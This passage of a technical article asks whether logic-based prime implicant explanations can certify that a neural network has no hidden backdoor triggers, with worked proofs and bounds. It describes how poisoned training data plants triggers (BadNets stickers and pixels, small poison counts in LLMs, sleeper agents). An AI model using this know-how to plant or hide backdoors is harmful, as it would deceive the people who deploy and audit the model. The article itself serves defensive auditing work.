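# Whether prime implicant explanations can certify that a neural network has no hidden triggers

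## What prime implicant explanations and hidden triggers are

A hidden trigger is an input pattern that switches a neural network to behaviour that ordinary testing does not show. A prime implicant explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees a network's decision, whatever the rest of the input contains. Most security tools for finding triggers are heuristics that can miss them. Prime implicant explanations come from the branch of explainable AI that uses formal logic, and they are proofs, which raises the question of whether they could certify that a network has no hidden triggers.

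Suppose an auditor receives a trained traffic-sign classifier from an outside contractor. It correctly classifies about nine in ten of the auditor's own photographs, which meets the contract's requirement. The auditor also has the network's weights, which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes as the standard setting for this kind of defence. But the auditor still has no proof that no small sticker on a stop sign would make the network classify it as a speed limit sign. Testing more photographs of ordinary signs would not provide this proof, because none of them shows such a sticker.

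### Explanations that are proofs

Logicians treat a classifier as a function κ that maps a list of features, each with a value from some range, to a class. A feature can be a pixel, a column of a table or a token position in a text. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. The definitions that follow don't depend on how κ works inside.

A partial setting gives values to some features and leaves the others open. It is an *implicant* of a class if every input that contains it gets that class, and a *prime implicant* if dropping any one of its values removes that guarantee. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) illustrates this with the formula (x or not z) and ((x and z) or y), over three yes/no features. The output equals x when z is 1 and y when z is 0. The setting x=1, y=1, z=0 is an implicant of class 1, but it isn't prime, because y=1, z=0 is enough to guarantee that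 class. This smaller setting is prime, because y=1 alone fails when z is 1 and x is 0, and z=0 alone fails when y is 0.

An explanation ties an implicant to one particular input. Let v be the input and S a set of its features. S is a *sufficient subset* if κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S. A *prime implicant explanation* is a sufficient subset from which no feature can be dropped. For the selector, the complete list is short:

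| x | y | z | Class | Prime implicant explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (x=0, y=0), (y=0, z=0) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (x=0, y=0), (x=0, z=1) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (y=1, z=0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (x=0, z=1) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (y=0, z=0) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (x=1, z=1) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (x=1, y=1), (y=1, z=0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (x=1, y=1), (x=1, z=1) |

Half of the inputs have two explanations. On the last row, x=1, y=1 suffices because the output is 1 whichever of the two features z selects.

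A companion notion asks what would change the decision. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features which, if changed suitably while everything else stays put, alters the class. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, use the case of Alice, a woman with a job who rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The classifier accepts only applicants who have a job and who are either male or own property, so it rejects her. "Not male, not an owner" is a prime implicant explanation: with those two values fixed, no change of job or address would help. "Not male" is a contrastive explanation, because changing that feature alone turns the rejection into an acceptance. (So is "not an owner".)

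### Where the idea and its names come from

Willard Quine used prime implicants in 1952 to simplify logical formulas, and Edward McCluskey extended the method in 1956. Archie Blake had proved the underlying principle in 1937. The method lists all the prime implicants of a function, then picks a few that together cover every case in which the function is true. This gives a shorter formula with the same behaviour.

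Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) extended prime implicants to explaining individual decisions in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. They converted simple probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams, which are graphs that give the same answer as the classifier on every input but allow exact logical reasoning. From these diagrams they read off "PI-explanations" of the classifier's decisions. One of their classifiers guessed the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, the decision had 30 PI-explanations, and the two shortest fixed nine votes each. With either set of nine fixed, the other seven votes could have gone any way without changing the decision. Across all possible voting records, the classifier had 506 PI-explanations.

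Decision diagrams can grow exponentially with the number of features, and this conversion worked only for Bayesian network classifiers. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) handled neural networks by writing the network as a set of constraints and giving it to a solver, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold at once. The procedure starts with all the input's feature values and tries removing each in turn. The solver checks whether the remaining values still force the decision, and the procedure removes the value only if they do. This takes one solver call per feature and produces a minimal explanation, meaning that no more values can be removed from it, though a different explanation may be smaller. The approach comes from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation, so the result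 is called an *abductive explanation*, or AXp. Ignatiev and colleagues pointed out that their minimal explanations are prime implicants.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, gave the PI-explanation a third name, *sufficient reason*, to distinguish it from the "complete reason", which is all the sufficient reasons for a decision joined by "or". They also proved that every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and that two inputs that share a sufficient reason must get the same decision. All three names are still used because the groups approached the concept from different directions. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls the abductive and prime implicant views equivalent, and prefers the abductive one only because it extends more easily to classifiers with many-valued features and to models that predict numbers.

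### What a trigger is and how poisoned data plants one

A trigger has a pattern p and a *target class* t. The pattern has a *footprint*, the set of features it overwrites, and a *content*, the values it writes there. Then x ⊕ p is the input x after p overwrites its footprint and leaves the other features unchanged. The trigger's *success rate* is the share of inputs x for which the network assigns x ⊕ p to t. Attackers rarely reach 100%, so the definition includes this rate.

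*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the earliest attacks of this kind, which is still the reference case. The victim sends a network architecture to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on a private test set is high enough. The trainer stamps a pattern on copies of randomly chosen training images, labels the copies with the class the attacker wants, and trains the network on them together with the original data. The network learns to perform the task on ordinary images and to output the attacker's class when the pattern is present.

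Gu and colleagues first used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a normally trained network with 99.5% accuracy, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the pixel. A second experiment used traffic signs, and the trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. With the yellow square as the trigger, the network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained network, and classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign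 with 95% confidence.

Tests on clean images miss this behaviour because the bottom right pixel is dark in every clean digit, so no clean image activates the rule that the attacker planted. A held-out test set measures accuracy only on inputs that resemble it. The same gap exists in testing language models, where researchers call models with triggered misbehaviour sleeper agents.

Gu and colleagues reported success with stamped images making up only 10% of the training data, which now seems far more than an attacker needs. Vassilev, in slides for the US standards agency NIST, puts the share that can induce failures in generative systems at about 0.001%. For large language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The number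 needed hardly grows with model size, so bigger training sets make the attacker's job easier.

Besides poisoning the training data, an attacker can manipulate the training procedure itself or change a finished model's weights while it is being distributed, as *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) notes. Some triggers also exist without anyone having planted them. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) searched small digit classifiers for working patterns and found some in networks that nobody was supposed to have tampered with. An auditor who worries about stickers has as much reason to care about unplanted triggers as planted ones, so a proof of absence has to cover both.

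### What a certificate of absence has to state

A *certificate* is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated domain. The program that issues it should be *sound*, meaning it never declares a false property true. If it also always reaches an answer, it is *complete*. With triggers, the first difficulty is stating the property to be proved.

A certificate that a network has no triggers must name the family of patterns it rules out. Without such a limit every classifier has a trigger, because an attacker can cover the whole image with a picture of a speed-limit sign. Pham and Sun allow any small rectangular stamp of a given size, at any position, provided that the content and position are the same for all images. They leave out triggers that vary freely from image to image, since ruling those out would include ruling out ordinary adversarial examples (small changes tailored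 to one input), which is already a hard problem. A certificate against small stamps does not protect against other families of triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) limits how far the trigger may move an input under some measure of distance, a definition that also fits a faint image blended over the whole picture. For language models, Kaneko drops the footprint and treats a trigger as any yes/no condition on the input, such as whether it contains a certain word or has a certain sentence structure or writing style.

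Even small triggers can have too many possible patterns to test them all. A digit image of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels allows 200,704 one-pixel patterns, which an auditor could test in full. But a stamp of three by three pixels fits in 676 positions, with about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible contents at each.

The certificate must also specify the inputs on which the patterns are supposed to fail. Pham and Sun measure success on a chosen test set, but one could instead use a probability distribution or every point in feature space, including images no camera would produce. This choice can hide a trigger. For example, if the auditor considers only "realistic" digits and counts a bright corner pixel as unrealistic, the certificate does not cover the single-pixel trigger of Gu and colleagues.

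The last parameter is the success rate θ that no pattern may reach. Setting θ to 100% gives a weak certificate, because it allows a pattern that works on 999 of 1,000 images. In a ten-class task, no certificate can set θ below 10%, because even a stamp with no effect leaves at least a tenth of the images in some class. Kaneko meets the same problem from the attacker's side, since a model that gives the attacker's output on every input has a perfect success rate but no trigger. Kaneko therefore counts errors both on inputs that meet the trigger condition and on inputs that do not.

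With those choices made, the two kinds of statement can stand next to each other:

- *Explanation of the decision on v by the subset S:* for every input x that agrees with v on S, κ(x) = κ(v).
- *Absence of triggers at success rate θ:* for every pattern p in the family and every target class t, the share of inputs x in the domain with κ(x ⊕ p) = t is below θ.

A prime implicant explanation and a certificate that no trigger exists both concern what partial settings of the input force, so one might hope to get the certificate from explanations. But an explanation starts from a single input and fixes some of that input's own values, while the certificate must cover all inputs and trigger values that may not occur in any of them. For example, when the selector's input is x=1, y=1, z=1, the explanation x=1, y=1 is correct and complete as a proof, but setting y=0 and z=0 in that input, or in any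 other, produces class 0.

The auditor's exact question is whether prime implicant explanations can establish that, for a given network and domain of inputs, no pattern in a given family reaches a rate θ. The explanations might be computed for a few inputs, a large sample or every input in the domain.

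## Proofs of what an exact explanation rules out

The guarantee in a prime implicant explanation covers untested inputs, including some that contain triggers. A single explanation therefore rules out certain triggers on certain inputs, and four short proofs establish which ones.

For example, a lender's classifier might have five yes/no features. Three of them, x1, x2 and x3, are facts about the applicant, and the lender wants to approve anyone with at least two of these equal to 1. The other two, t1 and t2, are formatting flags on the application form and should not matter. But an attacker has altered the classifier so that it also approves every application with t1 = t2 = 1. The trigger is the pattern t1 = 1, t2 = 1, its footprint is {t1, t2}, and its target class is approval. It succeeds on all 32 possible inputs, since setting both flags to 1 always leads to approval. On the 24 inputs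 where the flags are not both 1, the classifier follows the lender's rule exactly, so tests on those inputs would find nothing wrong.

The table gives the explanations of four inputs, with features in the order x1, x2, x3, t1, t2. Each explanation fixes its features at the input's values. The two inputs ending in 1, 1 are copies of the other two with the trigger added.

| Input | Decision | Prime implicant explanations | Contrastive explanations |
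|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,0,0) | deny | {x1,x2,t1}, {x1,x2,t2} | {x1}, {x2}, {t1,t2} |
| (1,1,0,0,0) | approve | {x1,x2} | {x1}, {x2} |
| (0,0,1,1,1) | approve | {t1,t2} | {t1}, {t2} |
| (1,1,0,1,1) | approve | {x1,x2}, {t1,t2} | {x1,t1}, {x1,t2}, {x2,t1}, {x2,t2} |

### Patterns that miss an explanation

*If S is a sufficient subset for the input v, no trigger whose footprint is disjoint from S changes the decision on v.* Writing such a trigger's pattern p into v gives an input v ⊕ p that agrees with v on S, so κ(v ⊕ p) = κ(v) by the definition of a sufficient subset. The proof doesn't depend on the pattern's content, so it covers every pattern with that footprint, even one that an attacker tailors to v. It also doesn't require S to be minimal. Minimality helps only because a smaller S is disjoint from more footprints.

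For the approval of (1,1,0,0,0), the explanation {x1,x2} proves that no values of x3, t1 and t2 lead to a denial. This doesn't help against the attacker, whose trigger turns denials into approvals. An auditor could explain all 12 approvals in which the flags are not both 1 without seeing t1 or t2 in an explanation. The denial of (0,0,1,0,0) is more informative because its explanations, {x1,x2,t2} and {x1,x2,t1}, each include a flag. The first proves that changing t1 alone cannot reverse the decision, and the second proves the same for t2.

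Conversely, if every explanation of v contains a feature in a footprint F, then some content written on F changes the decision on v. Otherwise the features outside F would form a sufficient subset, and reducing it to a minimal sufficient subset would give an explanation with no features in F.

Darwiche and Hirth proved the same equivalence while studying discrimination. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, can alter it, and they show that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature. The result applies to triggers if "protected" is replaced with "in the footprint". In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob failed the exam but meets the other conditions, so his admission has two sufficient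 reasons, "good grades, male" and "good grades, rich hometown". The decision is biased because each reason contains a protected feature, gender in one and hometown in the other, even though no protected feature appears in both. The two flags play the same role in the denial of (0,0,1,0,0).

This test requires a complete list of explanations. When all three features of the selector from the previous section are 1, the explanations are {x,z} and {x,y}. Darwiche and Hirth point out that some algorithms may miss {x,y} because they work from a prime implicant cover, a selection of prime implicants that together reproduce the function. An auditor who saw only {x,z} would wrongly conclude that changing z could alter this decision.

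They also prove that a classifier makes at least one biased decision if and only if some decision, biased or not, has a sufficient reason containing a protected feature. Suppose Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Good grades and passing the exam are enough to admit her, so her admission is unbiased. But good grades and a rich hometown are also a sufficient reason, which proves that the college would treat some other pair of applicants differently because of their hometowns. To prove the general result, they drop the protected features from such a reason. Because the reason was prime, the remaining features no longer guarantee the decision, so some input containing them gets a different class. Changing the protected features in that input back to their values in the reason restores the original class. This gives two inputs that differ only in protected features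 and get different decisions.

So a single explanation of the denial is enough to prove that one of the flags influences the lender's classifier. The explanation {t1,t2} for the triggered approval of (1,1,0,1,1) also proves this, even though {x1,x2} alone would have led to approval.

The analogy is weaker in practice because an auditor can look up which features the law protects but doesn't know where the footprint is. The explanations of the denial contain x1 and x2 as well as a flag, and the flag is suspicious only to someone who knows the lender's intentions. On a photograph of a stop sign, the pixels where a sticker might go also help to identify the sign, so finding them in an explanation is no evidence of tampering. Dependence on a set of features is also a much weaker property than a trigger, which needs one fixed pattern that works on a large share of inputs.

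### Triggers that work on every input

*A pattern that produces the target class when written into any point of feature space is an implicant of that class.* If an input z already contains the pattern p, writing p into z changes nothing, so κ(z) = κ(z ⊕ p), which is the target class. Conversely, any implicant p of the target class is such a pattern, because x ⊕ p always contains p. Triggers with a 100% success rate over the whole feature space are therefore exactly the implicants of the target class.

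*Such a trigger clashes with every sufficient subset of every other class*, meaning that it sets at least one feature to a different value than the subset does. Otherwise, one input could contain both and would have to belong to two classes. In the example, the trigger clashes with x1=0, x2=0, t1=0 on t1 and with x1=0, x2=0, t2=0 on t2.

This lets an auditor eliminate candidate triggers. There are 243 patterns over the five features, since a pattern can set each feature to 0, set it to 1 or leave it open. If one explanation of a denial is x1=0, x2=0, t1=0, a perfect trigger for approval must set at least one of those three features to 1, which rules out 72 patterns. Adding the other explanation of the same denial raises the total to 96. Any trigger that flips v must clash with every explanation of v, however it performs on other inputs.

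*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves the general theorem behind this. Its explanations are the prime implicants of a class, so they belong to the class rather than to an input. A *counterexample* to a class is a minimal partial setting that forces some other class. The paper presents this as a generalisation of adversarial examples, including some universal ones that work across many inputs. The theorem states that every explanation of a class clashes with every counterexample to it. A perfect trigger, once trimmed of any values it doesn't need, is a counterexample to every class except its target.

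The paper's example uses rules that predict whether a diner will wait for a restaurant table. One explanation of "yes" is that the restaurant has some customers and the estimated wait is not over an hour. The other is that it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price range and the estimated wait is not over an hour. "Estimated wait over an hour" contradicts both explanations and is a counterexample by itself. Formally, it is a perfect one-feature trigger for "no", although it is also a sensible rule.

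The theorem thus applies equally to triggers and legitimate reasons. In the lender's classifier, x1=1, x2=1 forces approval just as reliably as t1=1, t2=1. Only the auditor's choice of pattern family separates the two, for example by allowing only patterns on the flags.

Every prime implicant explanation of a decision is an implicant of the predicted class, so it is also a perfect trigger for that class. An explanation of a handwritten 7 that fixed only three pixels would prove that most stamps cannot change the decision on that image, but stamping the same three pixel values on any other digit would make the network classify it as a 7. If a network has no perfect trigger of k or fewer features, every explanation of its decisions must therefore contain more than k features.

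A complete list of the target class's prime implicants would show whether a family contains a perfect trigger. It does if and only if some pattern in the family contains a prime implicant from the list. Ignatiev and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such a list. At each step, it finds a smallest partial setting that conflicts with every counterexample found so far, and uses a solver to check whether this setting forces the class. If it does, the algorithm adds it to the list. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input from another class, which the algorithm reduces to a new counterexample. On the lender's classifier, with approval as the class to explain, the list would consist of the three pairs of applicant features and the pair of flags.

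When there are more than two classes, an ordinary explanation proves more than the auditor needs. If the worry is a trigger that turns digits into 7s, then for an image of a 3 it is enough to guarantee that the decision is never 7. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (Béjar, Morgado and colleagues, 2023) defines explanations that keep the decision within a chosen set of classes. They were developed for inputs with missing values, such as a patient record without a temperature reading, but the set can also be every class except the target. An auditor can obtain such an explanation by dropping more features from an ordinary one, so it may miss more footprints, and the proof that a missed footprint is harmless still works.

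### Explanations of inputs that contain the trigger

*If a trigger p changes the class of an input v, every prime implicant explanation of the triggered input v ⊕ p contains at least one feature that the trigger changed.* Suppose an explanation S contained no such feature. Then v would agree with v ⊕ p on S and get the same class, but the trigger changed the class. For (0,0,1,1,1), which was a denial before the attacker set the flags, the only explanation is {t1,t2}.

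The result holds only if the trigger flipped the input's classification. The input (1,1,0,1,1) also contains the trigger, but the classifier would have approved this applicant anyway, and {x1,x2} is a valid explanation with no trigger feature. The explanation an auditor gets depends on the order in which the solver-based procedure tries to drop features. The procedure returns {t1,t2} if it tries to drop the applicant's features first, and {x1,x2} if it tries to drop the flags first.

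This result could help investigators after an incident, when they have a photograph of a stop sign that a network misclassified. If a sticker caused the error, every explanation of the misclassification includes at least one pixel that the sticker changed. An explanation may also include features that the sticker didn't change. For example, setting x1=1 in (0,1,0,0,0) produces an approval whose only explanation is {x1,x2}, even though the pattern didn't change x2.

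An auditor who has never seen the trigger can still learn something from clean inputs, because every explanation of an input that a trigger can flip must include at least one feature in the trigger's footprint. For the one-pixel trigger of Gu and colleagues, the bottom right pixel must appear in every explanation of every clean digit that the trigger flips. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, state more generally that any feature that can flip a decision alone belongs to all of its explanations, and that whenever two features can flip it together, every explanation contains at least one of them. A dark corner pixel that repeatedly appears in explanations of digits deserves a closer look. However, an untampered network may also change its decision when a background pixel takes an extreme value, and that pixel would then appear in every explanation of the digit. The auditor cannot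 tell from explanations of one image whether the same pixel value would flip the decision on thousands of others.

These facts are instances of a *hitting-set duality*. A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one element with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any one input, the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that hit all the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The paper derives this from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct proof is short. Changing the features in a set Y can alter the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. They are not sufficient exactly when they contain no abductive explanation, which means that Y hits every abductive explanation. The minimal sets with this property are the contrastive explanations.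 The other half follows similarly, because a set is sufficient exactly when its complement contains no contrastive explanation, which means that the set hits every contrastive explanation.

The table can serve as a check. The two explanations of the denial of (0,0,1,0,0) share x1 and x2, so either feature alone hits both. The set {t1,t2} also hits both, with one flag in each. The contrastive explanations of this denial therefore include the attacker's footprint, along with two legitimate ways of winning approval. For (1,1,0,0,0), neither kind of explanation contains a flag. The two kinds agree because a feature belongs to some abductive explanation of a decision if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one, as Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*. An auditor who found no suspicious features in a complete list of one kind would therefore find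 none in the other.

Marques-Silva also compares this duality with the 2019 theorem on explanations and counterexamples. The hitting-set version relates sets of features on one fixed input, and the new values can be whatever that input requires. The 2019 version relates partial settings with specific values, each of which must force its class on the whole feature space. A typical trigger writes the same values on every input, as a counterexample does, but it may fail on a few inputs and so not be an implicant of any class. Neither duality directly gives the trigger's success rate, though explanations do give a bound.

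### Bounds on size and success rate

*If a trigger flips an input, its footprint must overlap every explanation of that input.* This is the contrapositive of the result about missed footprints. One explanation per input, whichever one the auditor computes, therefore limits both how small a trigger can be and how often it can succeed.

Suppose three inputs outside the target class have the explanations {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, where the numbers stand for features. A trigger that flips all three inputs must touch every explanation. No feature belongs to two of them, so the trigger's footprint must have at least three features. Overlapping explanations give weaker bounds. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) gives the example {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. Features 2 and 4 together touch all three explanations, so the lower bound is two features.

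Their paper contains the closest published counterpart to this bound. They define a global contrastive reason as a set of features through which one can change the decision on every input, and they prove that the smallest such set is the smallest set that shares a feature with every sufficient reason of every input. A trigger's footprint differs because it only has to work on inputs outside the target class, since the others already get the target decision. In the lender's classifier, {t1,t2} is the footprint of a perfect trigger but not a global contrastive reason, because changing the flags cannot undo the approval of (1,1,0,0,0).

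The other difference makes the attacker's task harder. A global contrastive reason allows different new values for each input, while a trigger must write the same values every time. Suppose two inputs of the same class have the explanations "feature 1 is 0, feature 2 is 0" and "feature 1 is 1, feature 3 is 0". Feature 1 appears in both explanations, but if it can only be 0 or 1, neither value contradicts both. A trigger that flips the classification of both inputs must therefore write at least two features, so taking the values into account can raise the lower bound on a trigger's size.

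For a single input, the size of the smallest contrastive explanation is the exact minimum number of features that must change to alter the decision. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) links the size of a feature set that can alter a decision to the number of features an adversarial example has to change. Setting x1 to 1 is enough to reverse the denial of (0,0,1,0,0), but reversing the denial of (0,0,0,0,0) requires changing two features. A perfect trigger for approval must therefore change at least two features, and the attacker's trigger is as small as possible.

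In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues gave an extreme case of the single-input bound using a network that distinguishes handwritten 5s from 6s. They reduced the images to black and white, fixed every pixel outside a 20-pixel patch, and enumerated all explanations within the patch for one image of a 5. Each of the 20 pixels was an explanation by itself. Any change inside the patch that alters the decision must therefore change all 20 pixels, and the only counterexample they found sets them all to white. Few explanations in practice can be this small, and the result holds only when the rest of that image is fixed.

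Bassan and Katz use hitting sets in the same way to compute a lower limit on the size of any explanation. They count the single features that can flip the decision, then add the smallest number of features that includes at least one from each remaining pair that can flip it. If many single pixels can each flip an image's classification, every explanation of that classification must be large, so few footprints lie entirely outside it.

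Let n be the number of inputs in a test set, m the number already in the target class, and h the number of other inputs whose computed explanation a footprint F touches. The success rate of any trigger with footprint F is at most (m + h)/n. For example, if 10 of 100 images are already in the target class and a stamp position touches the explanations of 25 others, a stamp at that position can succeed on at most 35 images, whatever its content. If the bound stays below θ for every position and every target class, the auditor has a certificate for this test set. Under Pham and Sun's test-set definition of a trigger, one explanation per image might therefore be enough.

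The bound would work only if the explanations are small or avoid most stamp positions. If an explanation contains half the pixels of an image, scattered at random, the chance that a given three-by-three stamp misses it is about 1 in 512. Even with a tenth of the pixels, the stamp would touch the explanation about 61% of the time. The auditor can do better by computing a separate explanation for each stamp position, trying to drop the pixels under the stamp first. If all of those pixels can be dropped, no content at that position changes the image's classification. If they can't, the image still counts against the network, although the content that changes its classification may not work on any other image. The bound can therefore fail to clear a network that has no trigger.

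The threshold θ must also be chosen carefully. In the lender's classifier, the pattern x1=1 produces approval on 26 of the 32 inputs, a success rate of 81%, but 20 of those were already approvals, so it flips only six denials. With θ at 80%, the classifier would fail certification because of a feature that the lender wants it to use.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, measure how much a set of features influences decisions on average, using a probabilistic version of the global contrastive reason. The score is how often the decision changes when the chosen features of a randomly drawn input are redrawn from the data and the others are held fixed. They prove that this score has diminishing returns as the set grows, which allows efficient approximations of the smallest high-scoring set on a fixed dataset. The score can understate a trigger's success rate because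 it averages over values that occur in the data, whereas an attacker picks one value that may never occur there. The trigger in the lender's classifier succeeds every time, but its two flags score only 3/16 if all 32 inputs are equally likely, and zero if the data contain only the 24 inputs where the flags are not both 1.

### From one input's region to the whole domain

An explanation that fixes k yes/no features covers a fraction 1/2^k of all inputs. The explanation x1=1, x2=1 covers 8 of the lender's 32 inputs, and x1=0, x2=0, t1=0 covers 4. Suppose an auditor explains the three approvals (1,1,0,0,0), (1,0,1,0,0) and (0,1,1,0,0). Together the explanations cover 16 inputs, half of the total, and prove that the classifier follows the lender's rule on all of them. All 12 inputs that the trigger flips are in the other half.

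Covering all 32 inputs takes ten explanations, four for approvals and six for denials, and none of them is redundant. The number needed can grow very quickly with the number of features. For example, a majority vote over 21 yes/no features approves when at least 11 are 1. Each input with exactly 11 ones has a single explanation, consisting of those 11 ones, and no two such inputs have the same explanation. Covering the approvals therefore takes at least 352,716 explanations, and adding two more features nearly quadruples that number. If the decision instead depended on whether the number of ones is odd, every explanation would contain every feature and cover a single input.

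Even one input can have too many explanations to list. Suppose the attacker had planted ten separate triggers in the lender's classifier, each with its own pair of flags. A denial of an applicant with x1=0, x2=0, x3=1 and every flag at 0 would then have 1,024 explanations, because each must fix one flag from every pair. The complete reason for a decision, a formula studied in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022), can stay small even when the number of such explanations is exponential. Here it would have 12 parts: x1 is 0, x2 is 0 and, for each pair, at least one flag is 0. Those parts correspond to the 12 contrastive explanations, ten of which result from the triggers. But the complete reason concerns only one decision, and computing it efficiently requires a classifier in a suitable logical form.

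Ignatiev and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper that their algorithm may have to enumerate exponentially many explanations and counterexamples, though they add that this worst case often doesn't occur in practice. A *global sufficient reason*, a single set of features that is sufficient on every input, could avoid this enumeration, because no trigger outside the set could change a decision. But Bassan and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that any feature left out must be strictly redundant, so the set often includes nearly all the features. For the lender's classifier, it includes all five and so excludes no trigger.

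These numbers are so large because the method covers inputs with explanations. A proof that doesn't use explanations can be much shorter. In the majority vote over 21 features, for example, a pattern that sets ten or fewer features leaves at least 11 open. If those are all 0, the vote is a denial, so no pattern of that size can force approval.

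## What weaker forms of explanation let through

All the proofs above require a sufficient subset to fix the decision for every setting of the other features. On images, this requirement often makes explanations too large to read and too hard to compute, so researchers have proposed definitions that check fewer settings. These explanations are shorter or easier to compute, but they fail to rule out some triggers that an exact explanation would exclude.

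Weaker explanations sometimes have the same name as stronger ones. *FAME* (2026), for example, uses "abductive explanation" for a version that holds only near the original input, so an auditor has to check the definition before relying on the guarantee.

### Guarantees within a radius

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) introduced the *distance-restricted explanation*. Given a distance measure and a radius ε, a set of features S is sufficient within ε of v if κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that agrees with v on S and lies within ε of v. The explanation is a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped.

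The classifier in their example takes three real-valued features and assigns class 1 when 0 < x1 < 2 and 4x1 ≥ x2 + x3. The input is (1,1,1), and distance is the sum of the changes to all features. Within a distance of 1, feature 1 is an explanation by itself, because 4x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3. Without a distance limit, the only explanation contains all three features. This classifier also has a one-feature trigger, since setting x2 to 10 produces class 0 on every input whose x3 is at least −2. The distance-limited explanation omits feature 2 because the trigger changes that feature by nine units, which is beyond the limit.

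Existing robustness tools, which search for a change of decision within a radius, can compute these explanations with at most one search per feature. This has made it possible to explain much larger networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) found that explanations generally get larger and take longer to compute as the radius grows, since a set of features that is sufficient in a small region may fail in a larger one.

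*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) explains a handwritten digit with a radius of 0.25, so its guarantee covers only images in which no pixel changes by more than that. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel can rise only to 0.25. A white patch on a black background changes its pixels by 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover any image with that patch. For the same reason, it doesn't cover the bright corner pixel of Gu and colleagues. Enlarging the radius doesn't help until it reaches 1, at which point it includes every possible image and the explanation is exact.

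Counting changed features instead avoids this problem. With a radius of nine changed pixels, the guarantee covers every three-by-three stamp that does not overlap the explanation, whatever pattern the stamp contains. Huang and Marques-Silva's definition allows this measure, and exact explanations are the special case in which the radius equals the number of features. An ordinary robustness tool can also check one stamp position at a time if the auditor lets only the nine pixels under the stamp change and sets their radius to 1.

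The usual small radius does rule out some faint triggers. If the network gives the same class to every image within the radius, the explanation is empty, as Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate on a two-feature classifier. In that case, no pattern that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 can change that image's class, even if it is blended over the whole image. If the explanation contains any pixels, the guarantee covers only faint patterns that don't change those pixels.

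Solvers that run out of time cause a different problem. The standard procedure keeps a feature in the explanation whenever the solver cannot determine whether it matters. De Palma and colleagues give an example of a network trained on breast cancer data with nine features. The explanation contains three of them, though the solver had found an actual change of decision for only one. The guarantee is still sound, but a footprint that touches only the unresolved features would count against the network without any evidence that a trigger works there. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a version that labels those features as unknown.

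Some faster methods keep the guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons into a smaller network and proves that any set sufficient for the smaller network within a radius is also sufficient for the original. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) makes a bigger change by fixing values the network computes internally, called latent features, instead of pixels. Every input that matches the explanation gets the same class. But a sticker covers pixels, so the auditor would also have to prove that the internal values still meet the explanation's conditions when the sticker is present.

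### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Marques-Silva justifies probabilistic explanations on the grounds that exact ones often contain more features than a person can keep in mind. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) define them for yes/no features in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. A set S is *δ-relevant* for an input v if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their values from v and the others are set uniformly at random. Setting δ to 1 gives the exact definition. For lower values, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, describe the explanations as easier to interpret but valid at most points instead of all.

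A trigger can fit into the remaining points. Suppose the trigger requires exact values for m yes/no features, and S contains none of them. A random completion contains the trigger with probability 2^−m. If the trigger is the only thing that can change the decision, S preserves the decision with probability 1 − 2^−m. For m = 10, this is about 0.999.

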